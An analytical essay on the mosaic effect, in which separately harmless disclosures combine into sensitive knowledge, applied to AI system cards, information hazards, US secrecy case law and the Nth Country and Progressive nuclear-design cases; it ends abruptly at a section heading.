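# The mosaic effect in public disclosures about AI hazards

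## What the mosaic effect is and how separate warnings can add up

The mosaic effect occurs when separate pieces of information, each harmless alone, reveal something sensitive when combined. The name refers to mosaic tiles, which form a picture only when placed together. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes the idea as a basic precept of intelligence gathering: an item of little or no use to its holder can become significant when combined with others, because the combination shows how they relate. US agencies have also cited the idea in court to justify keeping records secret. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument.

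The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules by which US federal agencies release data. Its *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) defines the mosaic effect as the risk that a release will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy or national security, when someone combines it with other available information. Before an agency discloses anything potentially sensitive, it must therefore consider other public data "in any medium and from any source". OMB's *Open Data Policy* (2013) had already imposed that duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*, the 2025 memorandum remains in effect. OMB had structured data in mind, such as tables and databases, whereas publications about AI hazards are mostly prose. The same reasoning applies to them, because a publisher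 who checks only its own document can miss risks that arise when someone combines it with other sources.

### Who publishes what about AI hazards

The central document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces these cards to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document giving a model's details, intended use and evaluation data. By April 2026, the card for one Anthropic model was 232 pages long, according to the personal blog kingjinsight.

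Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarises the company's cards, gives an idea of what they contain. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, covers political even-handedness and honesty as well as catastrophic risks. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measures the model against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. It treats Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon, and it deploys filters meant to block that help. This is a grave statement, but it doesn't describe what the help consists of.

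Some of this publishing is compulsory. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with annual gross revenues over $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card satisfies the requirement. The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, it includes a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, among other harms.

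People outside the developers also write about the hazards of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the security company Gray Swan together built a test of how well models resist hidden malicious instructions, and Anthropic publishes the results. Researchers also collect records of AI incidents, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose. The same model may therefore appear in its developer's card, an outside evaluation and an incident report, and the writers of these documents may not have agreed on what to leave out.

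### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary for harm of this kind. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He leaves aside the harm that false information can do. He distinguishes six modes in which information passes from one person to another, each with its own hazard.

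| Hazard | What creates the risk | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific data | A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon |
| Idea | A general idea, without the details | The idea that fission could power a bomb |
| Attention | Pointing at something already known | Defenders who dwell on one class of weapon |
| Template | An example that others imitate | A bad role model |
| Signaling | What an act or statement reveals about its author | A scholar who loses standing by working on a topic that attracts cranks |
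| Evocation | The manner of presentation | A vivid account that stirs what dry prose would leave dormant |

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect into six types: adversarial risks, risks to social organisation and markets, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology systems (where he lists an "artificial intelligence hazard"), and risks from development. Warnings about dangerous AI abilities mainly raise adversarial risks, particularly what he calls enemy hazard, the risk that an enemy or potential enemy grows stronger by learning something. Bostrom says he does not estimate how common or serious the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so a reader can use his typology to name the risk in a system card but not to decide whether the developer should have published.

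An attention hazard is the risk that publicity points people to a dangerous possibility they had overlooked or dismissed. It is the hazard that matters most for vague warnings, because a warning can create it without containing any detail. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to find out which is most likely to work, so defenders who concentrate their public discussion on the greatest vulnerabilities help him search. Further discussion can make even a known idea more salient, so "everybody knows this already" is a weaker defence than it sounds.

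*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases that offer some support. When states publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and started its own programme. Al-Qaeda began its bioterror programme after American officials voiced concern about bioterrorism. The paper describes both cases only briefly, and motives are hard to establish after the fact. If these accounts are right, a public warning supplied the motive in each case, but the means had to come from elsewhere.

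### Three ways in which disclosures combine

A combination lock makes the differences easy to see. Picture four dials with ten digits each, and a person who gets one try.

Complementary pieces of information each supply a different part of what the task requires. If one document contains the first digit of a code and another contains the third, someone who reads both knows two digits, though each document gives only one. Bostrom's burglar is in this position, knowing both where the household keeps its money and when the owners will be back.

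With corroboration, several sources report the same digit. The person at the lock trusts that digit more than before but has no new one.

In narrowing, which is less obvious, each report rules out some possibilities without stating the answer. A remark that the first digit is odd cuts the possible four-digit combinations from 10,000 to 5,000, and another that the second digit is above four cuts them to 2,500. About fourteen clues of that strength, if none overlapped, would identify the combination even though no report had stated a digit.

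Negative results also narrow the search, since a reader who learns that a model failed at some task knows where not to spend time. A visible gap can do the same, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. California lets developers redact for public safety, but they must describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a public log of the categories of material a research team has withheld. Both measures are meant to stop publishers from hiding things for bad reasons, but even when the reasons are good, each gives readers a small clue about where the sensitive material lies.

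### The value of one more piece

Many harmful projects need several complementary pieces of information. According to Lewis and colleagues, each piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous because revealing them removes the most difficulty.

Suppose a task needs four pieces of information, and a person who looks for them has a 0.1 chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If somebody publishes one piece, the chance rises to 0.001, an increase of 0.0009. If the other three pieces are already public, publishing that same piece raises the chance from 0.1 to 1, an increase of 0.9. Publication multiplies the chance by ten in both cases, but the increase is a thousand times as large in the second.

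If *p* is the chance that a person finds a given piece unaided, publishing it adds (1 − *p*) times the product of the chances for all the other pieces to the person's chance of finding every piece. That product grows as the other pieces become known, which explains the first half of the principle. To illustrate the second half, suppose three pieces are easy to find, at 0.5 each, and one is hard, at 0.01. The chance of finding all four is then 0.00125. Publishing an easy piece doubles it to 0.0025, while publishing the hard one multiplies it by a hundred, to 0.125.

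This complicates the most common defence of a disclosure, that the material is already public. Lewis and colleagues accept a version of that defence, since they hold that information should add significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available sources already give before it counts as high risk. A system card that repeats a published fact adds nothing, because *p* for that fact is already 1. But when a large public literature already supplies most of the other pieces, a new fact does more harm than it would if little had been published. A publisher who points to the existing literature therefore has to know whether the disclosure repeats a published fact or adds a new one.

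People can also disagree about *p* itself. In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and critics feared that the finding might apply to smallpox. Another Australian group replied that anyone could have predicted the result. If that was right, *p* was high and the paper revealed little. The critics could answer that a possibility nobody has tried is easy to overlook. Lewis and colleagues treat the result as a comparatively large piece of the puzzle.

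This calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption, which will often be false. Suppose one person in ten is an expert who would find all four pieces, and the other nine would find none. The chance that a random person finds any given piece is still 0.1, but the chance of finding all four is now 0.1 instead of 0.0001. Publishing a single piece changes nothing, because the experts already had it and everyone else still lacks three. Lewis and colleagues reach a related conclusion. Where the likely bad actors are few and highly capable, defenders can share easily discovered facts widely, since such actors probably know them already. Where they are many and unskilled, most may be unable to find even an easily rediscovered fact on their own. The assumption can also fail in the other direction across documents. When one piece tells the reader where to look for the next, publishing it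 helps the reader more than independence would imply.

A probability of 1 in these sums means only that the person has all the information, not that they are certain to do harm. They may still lack money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the hardest piece may be tacit knowledge. If so, documents could accumulate for years without supplying it.

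Withholding the hardest piece is sometimes a mistake, even though it looks like the obvious policy. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins. The alarm had lasted several years, and wider access might have corrected it sooner.

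### Three reports, or one report three times

Corroboration needs a different calculation because it changes the reader's confidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI models can now give real help with some harmful task. Then a report appears that supports this claim, and it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the odds by three, which is called the likelihood ratio.

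Three independent reports of this strength multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, or 3:1, a probability of 75%. If all three reports describe the same test, however, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Reports that share only some of their evidence give a probability in between.

Someone who would fund a project only at better than even odds would go ahead in the first case but not in the second, so it matters which case the AI literature resembles. Anthropic's summaries show how dependence arises in practice. The company concludes that neither Claude Sonnet 5.5 nor the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 crosses its higher threshold for automating AI research, in both cases because the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross it. This is sensible testing practice, but a reader who counted the three models as three separate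 findings would be counting one determination three times. Shared benchmarks create a milder version of the problem. Developers who run the same test on different models produce new data, but any flaw in the test affects all of their results.

Readers can get this wrong, and a careless reader may arrive at 75% when the evidence warrants 25%. Repetition can therefore add to an attention hazard even when it adds no evidence. Bostrom's remark about salience supports this, since he treats the amount of "buzz" around an idea as one index of how much can be gained from it.

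### How much a reader could do with the picture

A reader may be better informed and still unable to act, so this reference sorts information using its own three-level scale, which neither Bostrom nor Lewis and colleagues use. With attention information, people know that something is worth trying. Targeting information helps them choose a tool, a target or a time. With execution information, they know how to do it. In the lock example, attention information is that the safe holds money, targeting information is which safe in the building has the weakest lock, and execution information is the digits.

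Anthropic's statement that a model could significantly help with a known weapon is at the attention level. A comparison of how well different models resist misuse would be at the targeting level, because it helps somebody choose among them. Execution information is found more in methods than in results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction for research on dangerous capabilities. It treats some assessment of these capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

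The ways of combining correspond roughly to the levels. Corroboration mostly strengthens attention. Narrowing tends to produce targeting information, because it eliminates items from a list the reader already has. In the lock example, narrowing produced execution information, but only because every item on the list was a complete instruction. Most real tasks come with no such list, so a reader who wants execution information needs complementary pieces, including the hard ones.

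The level also depends on who is reading. Bostrom notes in his discussion of idea hazards that a suitably prepared developer may need only a general idea, because they can work out the details themselves. A sentence that only makes a novice curious may give a specialist the last piece of information they need.

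## The mosaic argument in American secrecy law

American judges have been ruling on mosaic claims since the early 1970s. *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) concerned what a former CIA officer could publish. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that a fact that seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to somebody with "a broad view of the scene". It added that courts are ill-equipped to review secrecy decisions about foreign intelligence. Later judges have tended to accept the old intelligence maxim about trivial facts together with this separate claim about who should decide.

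Most of the later disputes arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that lets anyone request records from federal agencies. An agency that refuses must show that one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 7(A) covers law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings.

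### Halkin v. Helms

*Halkin v. Helms* (D.C. Circuit, 1978) arose from a surveillance lawsuit rather than a FOIA request. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued government officials and three communications companies, claiming that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had intercepted their international calls and telegrams without warrants. To continue, they needed the NSA to say whether it had acquired their messages. The Secretary of Defense refused and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

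The plaintiffs wanted only a yes or no on whether the NSA had intercepted each of them, and argued that the answers would not reveal which circuits it monitored or how. The judges called the argument naive. A foreign organisation that had been in touch with several plaintiffs would know which circuit it had used for each, so it could compare the answers. Suppose it had reached three plaintiffs over one circuit and two over another. If the NSA confirmed that it had intercepted only the first three, the organisation would know which circuit to stop using. This inference is an example of narrowing, and it depends on the noes as well as the yeses.

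The court generalized from this, writing that intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, and that analysts can fit thousands of innocuous scraps together to show how the whole operates. It upheld the privilege in full, so the plaintiffs could not pursue the claims that depended on interception.

The inference about circuits is sound, but much was already public. A Senate committee had described SHAMROCK, the programme through which the companies gave the NSA telegrams entering and leaving the country. The trial judge had concluded that confirming interceptions from that source would pose no further threat. In a separate case, the government had admitted acquiring six of one man's messages. The appeals court answered that an admission in one case did not oblige the government to make another. Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full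 court to rehear the case, accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief" for not checking the government's secret affidavits against what the public already knew. He had read those affidavits himself, so access to the secret evidence does not fully explain the disagreement.

### CIA v. Sims

Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA paid for MKULTRA, a programme of research into chemical, biological and radiological means of controlling human behaviour. Some researchers gave LSD and other drugs to people without their knowledge, and at least two people died. In 1977 John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, asked the CIA for the programme's grant proposals and contracts and the names of the institutions and researchers involved. The CIA released all the proposals and contracts, and named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named. It withheld the names of 21 other institutions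 and of all 185 researchers.

The CIA argued that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom a 1947 statute protected. It also made a mosaic argument for withholding the names of their institutions. A university's name alone does not identify a researcher, but the Director of Central Intelligence believed that an observer who knew about the project could often use it to work out who the researcher was. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted both arguments in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). It held that the Director deserved great deference because he knows "the whole picture" and judges do not.

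This mosaic claim was unusually precise. Readers of the released proposals already knew what the subprojects had studied, and the 185 researchers were spread over about 80 institutions, an average of just over two at each, so an institution's name could plausibly be enough to identify a researcher. But the CIA had already named 59 institutions, apparently without asking the researchers who had worked there. If naming the other 21 would identify researchers, naming the 59 presumably did too. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the Director may weigh the harms and benefits of each release. That is a reason to let him decide, but it does not show that the 21 names were more revealing than the 59.

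Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but complained that the majority had adopted wholesale the CIA's "sweeping" definition of a source. The agency had not relied on Exemption 1, under which judges check whether officials classified a document properly. The Department of Justice has noted that the CIA had declassified the information at issue years earlier.

### Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice

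After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agents interviewed more than a thousand people. They detained 762, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), and the government deported most of them after charging them with immigration violations. In October 2001 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Justice Department for the detainees' names and lawyers, the dates and places of arrest, and the reasons for detention. The groups cited press reports of mistreatment.

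The department argued that a single name might mean nothing, but the full list would show terrorist groups where the investigation was concentrating and which of their members investigators had missed. The trial judge rejected this mosaic claim as a matter of law, reading Exemption 7(A) to require an individual assessment of each disclosure and concluding that only Exemption 1 allowed mosaic arguments. The judge ordered the release of the names but gave detainees the right to opt out.

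The D.C. Circuit reversed that order, 2–1, in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). The majority held that officials deserve the same deference on national security whichever exemption they cite, and that the government's prediction of harm was reasonable. The government could withhold the names and everything else in dispute.

Judge David Tatel dissented. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court withholds detainee names in 'deference' to agency expertise* (2003), he wrote that the requesters had offered ample evidence of wrongdoing, and that the public's interest in how the government treated detainees clearly outweighed the detainees' privacy. The committee, itself a plaintiff, also reported that the department's Inspector General had since raised serious questions about official assurances, repeated by the majority, that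 every detainee had access to a lawyer and the courts. The majority had relied on the department's word for both these assurances and the separate mosaic claim.

The majority stressed that the plaintiffs wanted every name. No single name would have completed the picture, but a full list reveals more than a partial one because it also shows who is absent. The same reasoning suggests that a partial list might have done much less harm.

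### Classification by compilation

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, sets out how US officials classify information. It was still in force when Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, studied how courts review decisions to withhold classified information. To classify information, an official must determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

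Section 1.7(e) extends this to compilations. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

A public staff list might show which engineers work at which site, and a public purchasing record might show what each site buys. Officials could classify a document that combines the two if together they reveal that one site is building a secret system and neither reveals this alone. If the purchasing record named the system, officials could not classify the document on this basis, because the record alone would reveal the secret.

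The second condition also excludes pure corroboration, because ten documents that repeat a fact reveal no association that one of them does not. Judges have gone further than the order by treating corroboration as a harm. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit reasoned that a full list of detainees could confirm what terrorist groups already suspected, and it quoted an earlier ruling that official acknowledgment "ends all doubt".

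The order applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it would not ordinarily cover a private AI developer's test results. Perlin also notes that a previous order had described classified information as information that would cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information", and that the 2009 order dropped this phrase. Courts continued to rely on the mosaic theory after the change.

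### From a fact to an argument for secrecy

Jaffer distinguishes the mosaic as a fact, that pieces of information can reveal more together than separately, from the mosaic argument. Governments have used the argument to withhold records, to silence people who would otherwise have a right to speak, and to collect information that citizens would otherwise keep private. In *United States v. The Progressive*, for example, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The fact that pieces can combine shows only that a release might do harm. To justify secrecy, a government also has to show that these particular pieces combine, that an adversary has or could get the others, and that the harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing.

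The mosaic argument can also support limits on the government. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes *United States v. Maynard*, in which police tracked a car by GPS for nearly a month. The judges reasoned that this could give the government a full picture of the driver's life, even though any one journey revealed little. In FOIA cases, the theory has instead supported government secrecy, and Just Security quotes Jaffer's description of the result as "a concentration of information in government hands".

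Pozen objects to the way agencies and courts have applied the theory, particularly since 2001. His first complaint is that mosaic claims are speculative, because they predict what unidentified readers will do with information those readers may or may not have. Judges sometimes acknowledge this. The Third Circuit called the FBI's declaration "to some degree speculative" but still deferred to it in upholding the closure of deportation hearings for people detained after the September 11 attacks.

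Pozen also argues that mosaic claims are unfalsifiable. In the deportation case, for example, Just Security reports the reasoning that information presented at an open hearing might help terrorists evade detection, while information missing from it might show them what investigators had yet to discover. Nothing that happened at a hearing could therefore count against closing it. The U.S. Supreme Court made such claims even harder to rebut in 1985, when it suggested that merely explaining why information must stay secret could inform a foreign intelligence agency. This means a requester may never learn the reasons for secrecy.

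The third danger is abuse. Almost any record could be part of some mosaic, so an agency can use the argument to hide records that are merely embarrassing. The records in all three cases related to alleged misconduct: warrantless surveillance, drug experiments on unwitting people, and the mistreatment of detainees. This does not prove bad faith, since sensitive programmes attract both secrecy and complaints. But the agencies had reason to avoid embarrassment as well as to protect security, and a judge who defers to them cannot tell which motive led them to withhold the records.

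### How closely judges look

Pozen also criticizes judges for rarely testing mosaic claims and argues for closer scrutiny. The mosaic argument discourages such scrutiny because, if a document's importance depends on the whole picture and only officials can see that picture, a judge has little to contribute.

Perlin measured how much the quality of the government's explanation matters. She collected federal decisions on Exemption 1 issued after the 2009 order, including all the relevant cases she found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. She scored the government's declarations, the sworn statements that justify withholding, from 0 to 3. A declaration scored 0 if it offered only boilerplate, such as a statement that a document "contained intelligence sources and methods". A score of 3 required a concrete harm and an explanation of how disclosure would cause it. Perlin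 scored the declarations without looking at the outcomes. Ten Yale students who did not know the study's purpose also scored a random subset, and their average scores matched hers.

| Declaration score | Decisions | Withholding upheld | Sent back or left undecided | Withholding overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
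| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

The government won about three-quarters of the time even with declarations that Perlin considered clearly inadequate. She found no statistically significant relationship between the quality of the declarations and the outcome, and concluded that most courts "simply rubberstamp" the government's claims.

The 76.2% figure is more persuasive than the absence of a significant relationship, which rests on small groups. A rough calculation that treats the decisions as independent puts the advantage of a clearly adequate declaration over a clearly inadequate one between minus 12 and plus 30 percentage points. The study could therefore easily have missed a large benefit from good explanations, if there is one. The sample also covers every kind of Exemption 1 claim, so it gives no separate success rate for mosaic arguments. *Sims* and the detainee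 case were decided under other exemptions.

Still, an older study that Perlin cites found a similar result. Requesters won fully or partly in six of 163 district court decisions on Exemption 1 within the D.C. Circuit between 1974 and 2012.

Closer review by a court can lead an agency to release records it had withheld. In 1981 the *Washington Post* requested records about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents. The court took the rare step of appointing a special master, who examined a sample and identified possible problems. The Defense Department then reconsidered and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. Its submissions to the court had not indicated that it was withholding a published story.

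Justia's summary of *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) describes a FOIA request for records of the FBI's thinking about the mosaic theory and its possible use in handling FOIA cases. The FBI won in the trial court, but the D.C. Circuit found its affidavit insufficient because it did not explain how the FBI had decided that the files it listed were unrelated to the request, or how it knew that certain files no longer existed. The court sent part of the case back. It did not rule on the merits of the theory, but its decision shows that a court can insist on a better affidavit.

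### What the adversary already holds

Requesters often argue that an adversary already has the information they are asking for. The government replies that no outsider can know what information an adversary has. In the detainee case, the D.C. Circuit agreed: "We have no way of assessing that likelihood."

The reply is stronger for some detainees than for others. A terrorist group would usually notice that one of its members had disappeared, and detainees were free to contact the press. But the judges pointed out that a group might not know about a member whom agents had held briefly, released and kept under surveillance. Publishing that name would ruin a source of information. Groups were also less likely to know about detainees who were not members, such as people who had attended the same mosque as a suspect. It is harder to see how the names of hundreds of people deported for immigration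 violations would together reveal how the investigation was proceeding, although evidence that a search is unfocused might help someone in hiding.

The reply fails as a general argument because officials do not know exactly what the adversary holds either. If that uncertainty were enough to justify secrecy, it would justify withholding everything. Uncertainty about *p*, the chance that an adversary finds a piece unaided, does not justify treating *p* as zero.

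Officials can also estimate the minimum a capable adversary could already know by searching public sources, since the adversary could have found anything a diligent search turns up. Bazelon wanted his colleagues to make roughly this check in *Halkin*, and it would have found the Associated Press report. Where the estimate depends on secret intelligence, a judge can review it in private, as the judges did in *Halkin*.

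Perlin proposes that agencies state in their declarations the probability that disclosure would cause damage. Such a number would be hard to check, because adversaries seldom reveal which documents helped them. But an official who has to write one down must first decide what sequence of events it refers to, which a boilerplate declaration does not require.

### Which pieces, which missing link, which reader

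Anyone who makes a mosaic claim should be able to name the pieces that would combine, the missing link the new release would supply, and the reader who could put them together. The government's claims in the three cases can be set out this way.

| Case | Pieces already held | Missing link | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halkin* | A record of the circuits used to contact each plaintiff | Whose messages the NSA acquired | A foreign government or organisation in touch with several plaintiffs |
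| *Sims* | The released proposals and knowledge of the research | The institution | A foreign intelligence service |
| Detainee case | Knowledge of where its own members were in September 2001 | The complete list of names | A terrorist group |

The last column matters most because in each case the reader contributes information that a search of public sources might not find. An agency following OMB's rule to consider other public data would miss a foreign organisation's own call records. An AI developer that redacts a system card under its own rules has the same difficulty, so anyone who claims that a test result completes the picture has to specify which reader they mean.

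## Nuclear weapon designs worked out from published sources

The judges in the secrecy cases had to guess what a skilled reader could assemble from scattered facts. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, set out to measure this by asking a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because analysts had begun to worry, after France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, about how many more countries could follow. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified records, has published the surviving documents.

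### The Nth Country Experiment

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had finished their doctorates in 1964, in subjects not closely related to weapons. Dobson had worked on atomic physics, Pipkorn on solids and Selden on liquid helium. Dobson wrote that he had never thought seriously about how to build a bomb.

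*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the rules. The physicists had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield". They could use any unclassified information and ask the laboratory to run calculations and experiments, but they had to specify exactly what they wanted. Staff replied in writing and volunteered no other information. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares the staff to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

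Other rules made the task easier by letting the physicists skip working out how to produce the nuclear material and assume that any material could be made into any shape. The experiment therefore tested whether readers could produce a design, but not whether a country could manufacture it.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years. That figure probably overstates the effort a hurried team would need. The physicists chose the harder of two known types of weapon, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and wrote that they could have submitted the easier type much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. But it might also lack Livermore's computers and support staff.

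Nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory gave it a "hypothetical test", in which the three physicists were to assume that an explosion had taken place and staff told them the results. Livermore's own calculations, which used computer programs the physicists had never seen, differed from some of their figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The overall verdict was still favourable. Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The reviewers had designed working weapons, so their verdict is much stronger evidence than the physicists' own opinion, but it still rests on calculations rather than a real test.

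### A secret reading list

Frank told audiences that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Almost everything else was secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document, so the three physicists needed security clearances to read their own work.

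Before releasing the reports, Energy Department reviewers removed most of the design, the main conclusions, the technical appendices and all discussion of the literature. The National Security Archive finds it hard to fault them for protecting design information, but thinks they probably went too far in places, since they may have removed from the 1969 report a decision that the 1967 report explains. The designers' full report is even harder to obtain. When a member of the public requested it through MuckRock, a website for records requests, officials said they had found it but that declassifying it would take "quite a long time".

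The reviewers also removed the bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. This makes sense if the hard part was choosing what to read. Dobson and Selden said that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions, and a reader could answer many of them from a list of the sources that turned out to matter. Such a list would raise *p*, the chance of finding a piece unaided, for many pieces at once, without adding any fact about weapons that was not already in print.

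### What the three physicists brought

An official at one of the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done this, and Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. That is still a large group, and a government that wanted a weapon would recruit from the equivalent group in its own country. The result is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with the same library.

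The three also had a head start on the Manhattan Project scientists who designed the first atomic bombs, because they knew that a bomb could be built and had a large technical literature published since 1945 to draw on.

Knowing that something is possible can save years of work, even without instructions. Suppose a team has four approaches to try, and each takes a year. If exactly one works and the team tries them in random order, it will need two and a half years on average. Telling the team which one works cuts this to one year. But if the team doubts that any of the four will work, it may give up after two failures. Telling it that one of them works, without saying which, is enough to keep it going.

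Confidence helped the Livermore physicists in a similar way. Selden reported an encounter outside the laboratory, though reviewers have removed the details. It only confirmed what the team already knew, but he came back more confident that they understood their subject, and Dobson wrote that this encouraged him too. They counted the encounter among the influences on the experiment.

### United States v. The Progressive

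Twelve years later Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, made a similar attempt in public. He combined open literature with interviews and site visits to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show that official secrecy was futile and to inform public debate. In February 1979 an editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked the department to check its technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those portions. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

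The government claimed it could classify public information if somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. This applied the mosaic argument to a private citizen's own reading. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

In March, Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He based the ruling partly on synthesis, finding that the article brought scattered public information together more completely and accurately than any earlier publication. He also found that it contained vital concepts that had never been public, and cited an affidavit to that effect from the physicist Hans Bethe. Public sources suggested several possible designs, he wrote, but none correctly described the type the United States used.

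Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill, since an author had to recognise which information was relevant, ask the right questions and guess well. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the millions of people who could have seen the photograph would have been able to do the calculation.

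A hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists, so Warren doubted that the article was a "do-it yourself" guide. He thought it could still help a medium-sized nation move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had neglected an elementary point about chain reactions, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. An idea that looks obvious in hindsight may therefore have a low *p* beforehand.

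His other evidence is weaker. He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American explosion, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. But he had just said that a bomb also takes heavy industry, and a country must want one as well.

Warren decided the case by comparing the consequences of the two possible errors. A wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He proposed that five mediators try to settle the dispute and said he would forbid publication if either side declined. He then issued the injunction, which to his knowledge was the first of its kind in American history. Warren weighed a certain loss against the worst conceivable one without estimating how much the article would raise the chance of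 the latter, and a judge could use the same reasoning to suppress almost anything about hydrogen bombs.

### Why the government dropped the case

The injunction lasted about six months. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which one newspaper published.

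After the secret appeared in print, the government dropped its case. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals dismissed the appeals in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court ruled on whether a synthesis of public facts can be secret.

The Argonne letter undermined Warren's main finding. If published sources already revealed the secret, the article's vital concepts were public, which left only the government's claim that synthesizing public information could itself be dangerous. The letter also amounted to another list of published works, which officials again treated as secret.

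### Confirmation by official reaction

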